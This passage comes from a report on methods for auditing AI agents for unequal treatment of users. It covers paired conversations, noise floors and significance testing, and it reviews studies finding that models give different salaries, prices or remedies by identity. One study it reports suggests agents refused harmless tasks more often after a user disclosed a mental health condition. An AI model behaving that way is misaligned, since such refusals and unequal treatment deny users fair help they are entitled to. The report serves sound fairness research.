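To find out whether the agent's own reply at turn 4 carries the effect forward, the tester can also replace that reply with the same neutral sentence in both copies and continue to turn 6. If the difference in decisions disappears, the cue probably worked through a guarded reply. If it remains, the remark alone is enough to produce it. Li and colleagues replaced replies one at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In the average conversation, 57.6% of the replacements left the final score unchanged, so an effect of this kind may depend on one or two particular replies.

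### Moving the cue

To test whether timing matters, the tester makes three pairs of conversations, with the cue at turn 1, 4 or 8. The agent always decides at turn 10, and neutral sentences fill the other two slots to keep the conversations equally long. The cue has to sound natural in each position. A borrower could mention at any point that they are at the mosque most evenings this month, but a reason for choosing the 20th makes sense only after the agent has asked for a date.

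A cue at turn 1 could influence the account lookup and everything after it. By turn 4 the agent has confirmed that the borrower is eligible, and by turn 8 it may have offered a date. If mosque-goers were at a disadvantage when the cue came at turn 1 but not at turn 8, the agent might be sticking to what it had already established. A larger disadvantage at turn 8 would suggest that recent remarks influence the agent more. But moving the cue also changes its distance from the decision, so the tester should run a second set of conversations in which the agent always decides two turns after the cue.

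Testing whether an effect differs between two positions takes more data than detecting an effect of the same size at one position. The tester subtracts one noisy estimate from another, which doubles the variance if the two sets of conversations are independent, so each position needs about twice as many pairs. A statistically significant effect at turn 1 and a nonsignificant one at turn 8 don't establish that timing matters, because the two estimates may be nearly the same.

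### What to vary and what to record

Abeliuk and colleagues call their framework for testing first-person bias Situated Interaction Auditing. It is built on their three types of cue: names and other surface markers, writing style and dialect, and stated identity, which includes the mosque remark. Surface markers often signal several traits at once. In Chile, for example, the name María Quispe signals both ethnicity and social status.

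The account lookup gives the lender's agent another type of cue, the borrower's name, before turn 4. The tester has to use the same name in both versions, and the result may depend on which name it is. The mosque remark might have more effect for a borrower called Daniel than for one called Imran, whose religion the agent may already have inferred.

The framework also has five design principles. *Semantic equivalence* means that the two versions contain the same information apart from the signal. If one borrower mentions a wheelchair repair, for example, the other should mention a repair that costs the same, or their finances will differ too. For most cues, the request itself should match word for word, but in a test of dialect only the meaning can match.

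Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested models that grade call-center staff. They inserted cues at natural points in real transcripts and used a language model to check whether each insertion changed the meaning. If the checking model found a change, they tried again up to three times and discarded the transcript if every attempt failed.

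*Ecological validity* means using cues that real people would give. *Multi-signal analysis* means testing cues both separately and together, for instance by crossing the names Daniel and Imran with the choir and the mosque. *Realistic interaction design* means basing tests on how people actually use these systems, with several turns where feasible. Abeliuk and colleagues haven't yet followed this last recommendation, as their case study of Chilean names uses single messages.

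The remaining principle, *diverse outcome measurement*, is to measure several kinds of outcome. Abeliuk and colleagues list richness of language, stance, coverage of the necessary information, consistency of facts, and numbers such as a suggested salary. They had chatbots in mind, so a test of an agent needs to add what the agent does. For the deferral, a reasonable log would contain:

| Outcome | What to record |
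|---|---|
| Decision | Grant, refusal, transfer to a human, or no decision by the last turn |
| Amount | Days of deferral, and whether the agent waives the late fee |
| Extra questions | Documents or explanations that the lender's rule doesn't require |
| Tool calls | Which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what settings |
| Turns to resolution | Turns until the decision, and whether the borrower gives up first |
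| Tone | Ratings of warmth, hedging and clarity |

Tool calls need their own row because what an agent says can differ from what it does. Burdisso and colleagues tested support agents with customers who wanted to change their address, which required verifying the account first. The agent running on Qwen3 14B asked for verification in every conversation but made the correct sequence of tool calls in only 56% of them.

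*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition in which models deciding on job applicants, borrowers and patients can ask for one more piece of information, and compares how often the models ask for each group. The test never supplies that information, so it can't measure what happens after the request.

Ratings of tone are less reliable than the other records. When Abeliuk and colleagues compared a model's ratings of how helpful answers were with the average human rating, the correlation was only 0.42. The rater should see the agent's reply with the cue removed, or the rating may reflect the borrower's religion instead of the agent's tone.

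### Outcome gap, flip rate and noise floor

Three numbers summarize the decisions. A granted deferral scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two scores in pair i, and n is the number of pairs.

**Outcome gap** = (1/n) × Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

**Flip rate** = (1/n) × (number of pairs in which Aᵢ ≠ Bᵢ)

Unlike the flip rate, the gap shows which group is favored overall. If half of the flips favor choir singers and half favor mosque-goers, the gap is zero, however high the flip rate is.

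The noise floor comes from running the same version of a scenario (one combination of account, request and conversation) several times. If R runs produce k grants, k(R − k) of the R(R − 1)/2 possible pairs of runs have different outcomes.

**Noise floor for one scenario** = k(R − k) ÷ [R(R − 1)/2]

If nine of ten runs end in a grant, 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, so the floor is 20%. The tester averages the floor over all scenarios.

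Now take an invented test with 400 pairs, each from a different scenario:

| | Mosque version granted | Mosque version not granted |
|---|---|---|
| **Choir version granted** | 300 | 28 |
| **Choir version not granted** | 12 | 60 |

The agent granted 328 of the choir requests (82%) and 312 of the mosque requests (78%), so the gap is 4 percentage points. The decisions differed in 28 + 12 = 40 pairs, a flip rate of 10%.

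McNemar's test assesses whether a gap like this could be due to chance. It sets aside the 360 pairs with matching decisions, because they contain no information about which version did better. If the cue makes no difference, each of the other 40 is as likely to favor the choir as the mosque, like a coin toss. The expected split is 20 to 20, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is the square root of 40. Without a continuity correction,

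z = (28 − 12) ÷ √(28 + 12) = 16 ÷ 6.32 = 2.53

A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about 1.1% of the time. The exact test, which uses coin-toss probabilities directly, gives 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 7.1 points. There is therefore decent evidence of a disadvantage for mosque-goers, but its size is quite uncertain.

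### What a 9% noise floor changes

If the noise floor is 9%, the 10% flip rate is no evidence that the remark had any effect. Identical conversations would have produced about 36 flips in 400 pairs, give or take six, and the 40 observed flips are within that range. Without a noise floor, someone might conclude that the remark changed one decision in ten.

The 28 to 12 split is still evidence, and its z is still 2.53. Random variation produces flips, but these should favor choir singers and mosque-goers equally often. A higher noise floor adds flips in both directions, which makes a real gap harder to detect, but McNemar's test already accounts for this by dividing by the square root of the total number of flips.

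Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the exact relation between the two quantities. Suppose the agent grants a scenario with probability p in version A and q in version B, with independent runs. The chance that a pair of runs disagrees is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which rearranges to

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

The cue adds only the square of its effect to the flip rate, so small effects barely change it. If the cue lowers the chance of a grant by 4 percentage points in every scenario, it adds 0.04², or 0.16 points, to the flip rate. In 400 pairs, that is less than one extra flip. A flip rate no higher than the floor therefore doesn't rule out disparate treatment.

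Because of the square, the flip rate also depends on how the effect is spread across scenarios. If the remark turned a guaranteed grant into a guaranteed refusal in 4% of scenarios and had no effect in the others, the gap would again be 4 points, but the flip rate would be 4 points above the average floor. The observed 10% is only 1 point above the 9% floor, which looks more like a small effect on many borrowers than a drastic one on a few, although 400 pairs are too few to be sure.

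The tester should measure the floor in both versions. Suppose the agent grants version A 80% of the time and version B 90% of the time. The floor is 32% for A and 18% for B, and the expected flip rate between them is 26%. A tester who measured only A's floor would see a flip rate below it and might conclude that the cue had no effect, even though it shifted the grant rate by 10 percentage points.

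Each kind of decision also needs its own floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases and found an overall floor of 8.7%. The floor was 2.2% for sending patients to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, for which they had given the agent no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Multiple-choice tests can be much steadier. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), rerunning a test of bias questions with a different random shuffle changed only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions.

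So assuming a floor instead of measuring it is risky. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests flip rates against an assumed 5%. At that rate, only 20 flips would be expected in the invented example, so the 40 observed would look like overwhelming evidence. The study does include a useful control, in which it makes 20 random word substitutions for every name swap, of the same length and in the same part of the text, and checks whether the name swap causes more flips than they do. The lender's tester could compare choir rehearsals with a bowling league to find out how much any change of wording matters.

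Bellibatlu and colleagues came close to a false finding in their pilot. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed six of 24 decisions, but rerunning the conversations with the original description changed five. They also discovered that they had added wording to one prompt in the reference version only, which disqualified the two results that had looked most like an effect.

### Repeated runs, scenarios and sample size

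Repeated runs are needed to measure the noise floor, and they also give a better estimate of the gap in each scenario. Setting the model's temperature (which controls how randomly it picks words) to zero does not always remove the randomness. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, three of the four models they ran on their own computer stopped giving different results across repeated runs, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave different results in 2.3% of comparisons.

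Even where it works, a zero-temperature test may not show how the agent behaves with customers. Suppose the remark lowers the chance of a grant from 52% to 48%. At zero temperature, that could turn a grant into a refusal every time, while the agent that customers use would refuse only slightly more often. Taking the majority decision of five runs has a similar drawback, because customers get one run. The tester should therefore use the same settings as the lender. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend running the versions in random order and recording the time of each run, since a company can update a hosted model without notice.

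Repeated runs of one scenario provide less evidence than the same number of runs spread across different scenarios. If the 400 pairs came from 40 scenarios with ten pairs each, a few unusual scenarios could produce much of the gap. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and the z of 2.53 falls to 1.51, which is no longer significant.

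One way to handle this is a bootstrap clustered by scenario. The tester draws 40 scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the runs from each, and recalculates the gap. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Li and colleagues did the same with conversations, keeping all the branches from each one together. The tester should likewise keep all forks from the same history together.

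A test that looks large can have few independent cases. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) changed the race and sex of patients in medical cases and compared each identity with a White man on the same case. One part of the study had thousands of responses but only six cases. If identity has no effect, the average difference in each case is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031. With seven identities to compare, no result on those six cases could have stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the researchers relied mainly on another 50 cases.

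They also report the smallest difference that each comparison could reliably detect:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, and 2.80 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance threshold. In the deferral example, s is about 0.31, so 400 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 4.4 points and about a 72% chance of detecting one of 4 points. With the same flip rate, an 80% chance of detection would require about 1,950 pairs for a gap of 2 points and 7,800 for a gap of 1 point. These figures assume one pair per scenario.

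The planner can use the noise floor as a first guess at the flip rate, provided it is estimated from enough scenarios. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated a noise floor of 13.6% from four cases and 8.7% from sixteen.

A nonsignificant result doesn't establish equal treatment. To support that claim, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap's 90% confidence interval fits inside a margin chosen beforehand. Young and Matthews used a margin of 10 percentage points for yes-or-no decisions. The deferral agent would pass by that standard, because its interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points, even though the gap is also significantly different from zero. That margin seems far too wide for a lender, since an agent could wrongly turn away one in twenty mosque-goers and still pass.

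### Many comparisons and fixed plans

A tester who tries six outcomes, three positions and four characteristics makes 72 comparisons. If the agent treats everyone the same, about four will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger part of their study, and the same calculation gives 69.

The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false positive. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the deferral decision is one of six outcomes with equal status, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0083, so the 0.017 from the exact test is too large.

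The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which makes it better suited to a broad search for problems that the tester will follow up. Holm's procedure seems more appropriate for a formal accusation against the lender.

Comparing many groups at once can also make random variation look like bias, because a larger set of random scores usually has a wider spread. If scores are normally distributed, the average spread of six is 2.25 times that of two, even without bias. Morla and colleagues overlooked this in an early draft. They gave each application six names suggesting different races and sexes, then compared the spread across all six scores with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times the difference, and they took this for a substantial disparity.

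The same thing happens with decisions. If an agent randomly refuses 10% of all requests, two identical runs disagree 18% of the time, and a set of six contains at least one disagreement 47% of the time. The tester should either compare the groups two at a time or measure the noise floor with sets of six.

Correction only works if the tester counts every comparison, including the uninteresting ones. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the metrics before seeing any results. For the deferral test, the tester might plan to use the decision at turn 6 as the main outcome and the cue at turn 4 as the main position, and treat everything else as exploratory. The tester should also fix the number of scenarios in advance. Adding pairs until the result becomes significant would produce far more false positives than the nominal 5%, unless the tester uses a sequential test designed for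 repeated checking.

The plan also needs a rule for conversations that end without a decision. If more mosque-goers give up after a request for pay stubs, excluding unfinished conversations would hide the effect that the free-running design is meant to measure, so it would be better to count those conversations as not granted. Young and Matthews had a simpler version of this problem with answers that their software couldn't read, and they tested whether such answers were more common for some identities.

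Morla and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple testing across every comparison, then realized that some comparisons used overlapping data and would count the same evidence twice. They changed the rule after collecting the data and reported the results under each version. Four effects remained significant under the new rule, six under the original one, and three under a stricter method. Young and Matthews finalized their hypotheses after seeing the results of the first part of their study, so they label the analysis exploratory.

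## How large are the measured differences?

Experiments on how models treat their own users have measured differences ranging from under half a percentage point in complaint decisions to nearly $16,000 in salary advice. The differences are most consistent when an agent can find out how wealthy the user is. Differences by race and gender vary more, and studies sometimes disagree about which group is treated better. In most of these experiments, the model receives the cue to the user's identity or wealth before its first reply, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether treatment changes mid-conversation, for example after a borrower mentions a mosque at turn 4.

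### The same question after different conversations

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether hints about identity in people's ordinary conversations affect a model's answers to later questions. The researchers used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had with 21 language models. The conversations average 3.4 turns, and the participants gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other details. The researchers placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. They prefilled the conversation, including the original replies, so the model under test wrote only the last answer. They tested every combination of conversation and question on Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

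Each of the five areas had about 100 questions. A user might ask whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache, whether an employer can fire them for taking medical leave, or whether they qualify for a government benefit. Other questions covered politically charged facts, such as whether school vouchers improve results, or asked what starting salary to request for a particular job. Each question included the relevant details, and a doctor confirmed that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on the user's demographic group. The models had to answer with "Yes", "No" or a single number.

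Kearney and colleagues found that in some areas, over half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black users than for White users, or for women than for men. On medical questions, Llama3's share for Black users was a little under half. For non-binary users, the share was around 10% to 20% across the five areas. The study counted any question with a p-value below 0.05, so about 5% would have counted by chance.

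These shares show how many answers changed, but not the size of the changes. With thousands of conversations in the comparison, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. The effects of gender and ethnicity on the yes-or-no answers seem to stay within roughly 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "Yes" to about 52.5%. The researchers also chose the versions of the medical and legal questions that left each model most uncertain, where a small effect is most likely to change the answer.

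The direction of the differences varied a great deal:

- On salaries, both models gave lower figures to non-White users than to White users, and to older users than to younger ones. Llama3 gave women higher figures than men, and Qwen3 did the same for non-binary users.
- On medical questions, both models were generally more likely to send non-White users to a doctor than White users. They were less likely to send older users and those of mixed ethnicity.
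- On benefits, both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified.
- On legal rights, Llama3 gave women and non-binary users more favorable answers than men. Qwen3 favored Black users over White users and disadvantaged users of mixed ethnicity, while Llama3 showed no ethnic bias.
- On political facts, both models gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users.

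The two models mostly sent the same groups to a doctor more often (a correlation of 0.68 across groups). On legal questions, the correlation was −0.52, so a group that did better with one model tended to do worse with the other.

The causes of these differences are hard to identify because the conversations were not matched pairs. Participants from different groups might have discussed different subjects, and some might have stated their identity explicitly. PRISM's organizers had asked many participants to talk about their values or something controversial, which probably revealed more about them than a request to move a loan payment would. Nearly all of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users may reflect region as much as race. The study does establish that an ordinary conversation on one subject can shift a model's answers on another.

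Other tests have not reproduced the finding that Llama3 favored women on salaries. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four models with 80,000 separate queries about job negotiations, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Llama3, and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another experiment, with 6,000 open-ended requests in which users stated their gender, the gap averaged $2,408.

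The models also advised men and women to negotiate for different things. In the open-ended experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 61% of the mentions of stock options were in advice to men, although the users had said nothing about their families or preferences.

Born and colleagues' result is better evidence about gender itself, since nothing else changed between their queries. But a name and a whole conversation may have different effects, even when they signal the same characteristic.

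### Wealth and the price of a flight

A personal agent can often learn about its user without being told anything. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it does, using 325,000 runs with 13 models. Each agent had to find a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan, or a PhD program in computer science. It could search a fixed catalog of 200 options, such as flights costing $91 to $883, and then had to recommend five.

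Priyanshu and colleagues invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five characteristics. A user could have high net worth or money troubles, a senior or an entry-level job, good health or a chronic condition, a stable or a disrupted life, and a home in a rich or a poor neighborhood. All 32 sent the same requests. The researchers then subtracted the average price of the recommendations for the 16 users with money troubles from the average for the 16 wealthy ones. The other four characteristics are balanced between these two groups, so they can't explain the gap.

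The user sent only one message, and the agent then worked alone for up to 20 steps. In the main condition, the agent had a tool that could look up any of the five characteristics, but no instructions to use it. Twelve of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in at least 87% of runs.

Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users on every errand for which they produced enough valid data. On flights, the gap ranged from $13 with GPT-5-nano to $198 with Claude Opus 4.8. On insurance, it ranged from $17 a month with Qwen3.5-2B to $284 with Opus 4.8. The largest reliable gap for PhD programs was about $3,800 a year, with Qwen3.5-35B.

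Some models treated all users almost alike. Qwen3.5-2B had small gaps because it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of runs. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of runs and still had almost no gap on flights, so an agent can read about a user's wealth without acting on it. More capable models didn't consistently have larger or smaller gaps. GPT-5 had a larger flight gap than its smaller versions, but GPT-5.5 had a smaller one than GPT-5.

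Priyanshu and colleagues also ran the agents with no information about the user. Compared with that baseline, wealthy users got flights that cost $85 more on average, and struggling users got flights that cost $51 less. Wealthy users got insurance plans that cost $172 a month more, and struggling users got plans that cost $14 a month less, though the true decrease could easily be zero. So most of the gap came from steering wealthy people towards expensive options. Struggling users may still have lost out, because the plans recommended to wealthier people also tended to have lower deductibles and broader coverage.

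To find the source of the effect, the researchers restricted what the agent could learn. The table gives the flight gap for three of the models.

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five characteristics | $107 | $177 | $198 |
| All except finances | −$11 | $17 | $4 |
| All except employment | $117 | $197 | $224 |
| Ten emails | $23 | $91 | $59 |
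| Any two of the ten emails | $68 | $175 | $248 |
| Subject lines only | $1 | −$1 | −$2 |

Blocking the financial information nearly eliminated the gap, while blocking anything else usually left it in place and sometimes increased it. When the agents couldn't look up employment, for example, the monthly insurance gap rose from $284 to $317 for Opus 4.8 and from $122 to $171 for GPT-5.5. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents gave more weight to the financial information that remained. Some of the increase could be noise, since each condition used the same 32 users.

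In the email conditions, the agent had an inbox with two messages about each characteristic instead of a user profile. The subject lines were the same for every user, so the agent had to open a message to learn anything about them. For example, "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for a wealthy user and wages of $31,400 for a struggling one. When the agent had access to the whole inbox, the average flight gap was about a third of its size in the main condition. None of the 13 models had a statistically significant gap when given only the subject lines.

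The gap was often larger when the agent could open only two emails than when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the two financial emails in 97% of the two-email runs, so in those runs it read only about the user's money. This suggests that a cue might matter less in a long conversation when other details surround it, but the experiment did not vary conversation length.

The clearest evidence of disparate treatment comes from users who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to struggling users. The agents rarely mentioned weighing cost against anything else. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8, so these two models mostly followed the instruction. A price limit in dollars was more effective, bringing the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The flight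 gaps in the table are averages over all request types, including these two, so the gap was probably larger for users who gave no preference.

These invented users' finances differ more starkly than real people's do, and the agents only recommended options rather than buying them. Still, the test used identical requests across 13 models from four companies, and the effect disappeared when the financial information was removed. This is therefore the strongest evidence so far that something an agent learns after receiving a request can change what it does.

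### Decisions on complaints and completed tasks

The deferral agent has to approve or refuse a request, and the measured effects of a cue on that kind of decision can be very small. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used real complaints about financial companies from the CFPB's public database. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, levels of education, social classes and types of neighborhood, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one. They were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Each system received only the written complaint, with no conversation.

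Priest set aside 1,000 complaints for a single final test. Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-class styles got slightly more generous remedies, but every gap in the rate of monetary awards was within half a percentage point. The largest was 0.47 points in favor of college-educated styles (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83), for GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money for 8.6% of the texts. Whether the writer seemed urban, suburban or rural made no detectable difference.

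A small gap would mean little if the systems ignored the complaints, so Priest also edited the facts. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. For each system, the difference in remedies between these two versions was at least 49 times the largest gap between styles.

Decisions on individual complaints were less stable than you would expect from the averages. Two styles of the same complaint got different monetary decisions in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the system. Much of this may be random variation unrelated to style. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again, it changed its remedy in 2.8% of cases, while its monetary decisions differed in 3.8% of style pairs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts any change of remedy, but a large effect of style seems unlikely given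 how close they are.

Some rewrites also changed the facts. Two models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but excluding these barely affected the results. Priest then rewrote every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social class by about 90%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps, and older and college-educated styles did slightly worse than the others.

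The one experiment that combined live conversations, real people and agent actions found a much bigger gap. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to chat with a retail agent running on GPT-4o. Each participant got four randomly chosen tasks, such as modifying or returning an order. The agent succeeded if it made exactly the right changes to the store's database and gave the customer the necessary information. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although there were only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers in that age group. Among younger adults, success rates did not differ significantly between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

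An 11-point gap would matter a great deal to customers, but it doesn't isolate disparate treatment, because participants wrote their own messages and didn't all give the agent the same information. In a sample of 45 failed conversations from across the study, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. They adjusted the dialect comparison for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI, but not for what people wrote. The agent might have treated Black customers worse, misunderstood their dialect, or received less complete instructions from them. A matched pair could separate these explanations.

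*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) controlled the wording better. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents with tools, which also includes harmless versions of them. Before some tasks, the user gave a short bio about working as a project coordinator and enjoying films. Another version of the bio ended with "I have a mental health condition."

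On the harmless tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.7% with the ordinary bio and 44.6% with the mental health disclosure added. GPT-5.2's score fell from 55.7% to 51.9%, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 75%. Part of the drop might come from the agents refusing harmless tasks more often. Adding the ordinary bio alone lowered Opus 4.5's score by 8.8 points, more than the disclosure did. The ordinary bio also had no sentence in place of the disclosure, such as one about a sore knee, so the drop after disclosure may not be specific to mental health. Yildirim found that the effects of disclosure in the study were modest and that not all remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

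### Wording, blame and warmth

When models don't refuse anyone, the remaining differences are in how they talk to people. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each request began with one of eight self-descriptions, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused any request, even partially.

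They then counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", and scored the replies for politeness, positive sentiment and negative tone. GPT-4 hedged most with younger men, who got roughly one more hedging word in every two or three replies than older women born in the United States (a Cohen's d of 0.4 to 0.5). Llama's replies to older immigrant women were less positive than those to younger immigrant men.

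This is weak evidence. Eight identities make 28 pairs, so four measures and two models give 224 comparisons, of which about 11 would be significant by chance. The researchers didn't correct for this, and their lowest reported p-value was 0.012. They also took only one reply for each combination, so they couldn't measure how much replies vary by chance. They present the study as exploratory, and its most reliable result is that neither model refused any request.

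Disclosing an identity can also change what a model treats as the cause of someone's problem. In *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), six models replied to people in distress who had mentioned a marginalized identity, a majority identity, or none. The disclosures had little effect on safety behavior. But replies to immigrants attributed the distress to their being immigrants in 14.3% of cases, while replies to students and teachers attributed it to that role in at most 1.4%. Immigrants were also among the least likely to be referred to support meant for them. Giving the models guidelines written for clinicians removed most of these references to identity.

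Sometimes the model responds to an identity the user never disclosed. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* describes a reply to a user who had disclosed only that she was a woman. The model answered as if she had come out as bisexual and treated her whole concern as a matter of sexuality.

Each of these tests examined replies to a single message. *Evaluating Supportive LLM Behavior Over Multiple Turns across Demographics* (Star, 2026), a poster at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, examined emotional support over several turns. A language model split 172 posts from Reddit forums for mothers, fathers, men, women and non-binary people into individual details. A simulated user then revealed the details one at a time while another model responded, so information about the person could come up at any point.

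Star used software to label each message as positive, neutral or negative, then checked whether the agent's tone matched the user's. It matched for 80.6% of mothers and 45.7% of fathers, a gap Star calls a "Dad Deficit". However, the mothers and fathers had written about different problems, and an agent that always sounds positive will match people who write positively more often than people who write bleakly, without treating anyone differently. A separate classifier rated empathy from 0 to 1, and its averages for mothers (0.514) and fathers (0.516) were practically equal. The highest and lowest averages, for women and non-binary people, were only 0.039 apart.

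How the user told their story made a larger difference. When the agent got the entire post in one message, its empathy score was 0.058 higher than in the first turn of the gradual conversation and 0.040 higher than that conversation's average across all turns.

### The results side by side

The table also includes Fang and colleagues' experiment with user profiles in memory. "Live" means the tested model wrote its own replies during the conversation.

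| Study | Cue and its place | Turns | Models | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney and colleagues | Anywhere in an earlier conversation | Prefilled, then one answer | Llama3 70B, Qwen3 32B | Advice and salary figures | Over half of questions affected in some areas; salary gap just over $400 at most; mixed directions |
| Born and colleagues | Name and pronouns in the query | One message | Four | Recommended salary | $1,594 to $15,915 more for men |
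| Priyanshu and colleagues | Wealth, found by the agent after the request | One message, then up to 20 live steps | 13 | Price of recommended flights | $13 to $198 more for wealthy users |
| Priest | Writing style throughout a complaint | One message | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Jev | Monetary award | At most 0.5 points |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Dialect, from the first message | Live, with real people | GPT-4o | Task completed correctly | 11.2 points lower for African American Vernacular English; no significant gap between countries |
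| Yildirim | Mental health condition, before the task | One message, then live steps | Several, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini | Score on harmless tasks | 6.1 points lower for Opus 4.5; about zero for GPT-5-mini |
| Fang and colleagues | Profile in memory, before the question | One message | 15 | Score on a test of emotional understanding | One to five points higher for advantaged users in six models; seven points lower in one |
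| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | Stated identity, before the request | One message | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B | Refusals and wording | No refusals; d up to 0.5 for hedging, uncorrected |
| *CompAIssionate Other* | Identity stated in a message of distress | Reply to that message | Six | Distress attributed to identity | 14.3% for immigrants; at most 1.4% for students and teachers |
| Star | Anywhere in a post revealed in pieces | Live, with a simulated user | Not named | Matching tone; empathy | Tone matched for 80.6% of mothers and 45.7% of fathers; empathy about equal |

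The numbers in the last column can't be ranked because they are on different scales, such as a $198 difference in flights and a half-point difference in awards. The table shows that well-controlled experiments can find both large and negligible effects. Born and colleagues found differences of thousands of dollars after changing little besides a name. Priest found almost no difference, even after changing the style of whole complaints. One possible reason is that Priest's systems worked from a definite set of facts and chose among three options, whereas a salary recommendation can be any number. If so, the lender's agent should be more consistent when it applies the twelve-month rule than when it decides how many days to offer.

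### When the cue first appears mid-conversation

No published experiment appears to measure an agent's actions after a user first reveals a protected characteristic partway through a conversation. Several come close. In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, the information arrives after the request, but the agent finds it by searching, and the user sends no further messages. Dabas and colleagues measured changes in tool calls, but the memories that caused them were available from the start and didn't concern protected characteristics. The agents in AgentFairBench, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, make decisions about people, but they receive a name at the start.

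Other researchers have varied when a user's details appear in a conversation, but without measuring an action by the model. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) compares giving a model the details in one block with scattering them over several turns, but in its example the user's age, job and education all come up in the first message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) varies where personal disclosures appear in a conversation, and reports that earlier disclosures can affect a model's behavior in addition to the effect of the current one. It varies how intimate the disclosures are but doesn't vary which group the user belongs to.

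The number of matched pairs needed for the missing experiment depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose the mosque remark lowered the deferral rate by half a percentage point, about the size of Priest's largest gap, and 3.8% of matched pairs received different decisions. A tester would need about 12,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, according to the formula for the minimum detectable difference. If the remark lowered the rate by 11 points, as in the comparison of dialects, and 20% of pairs received different decisions, about 120 pairs would be enough. The invented deferral test, with 400 pairs, would very probably detect the 11-point effect but miss the half-point one.

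## What can make a paired test misleading?

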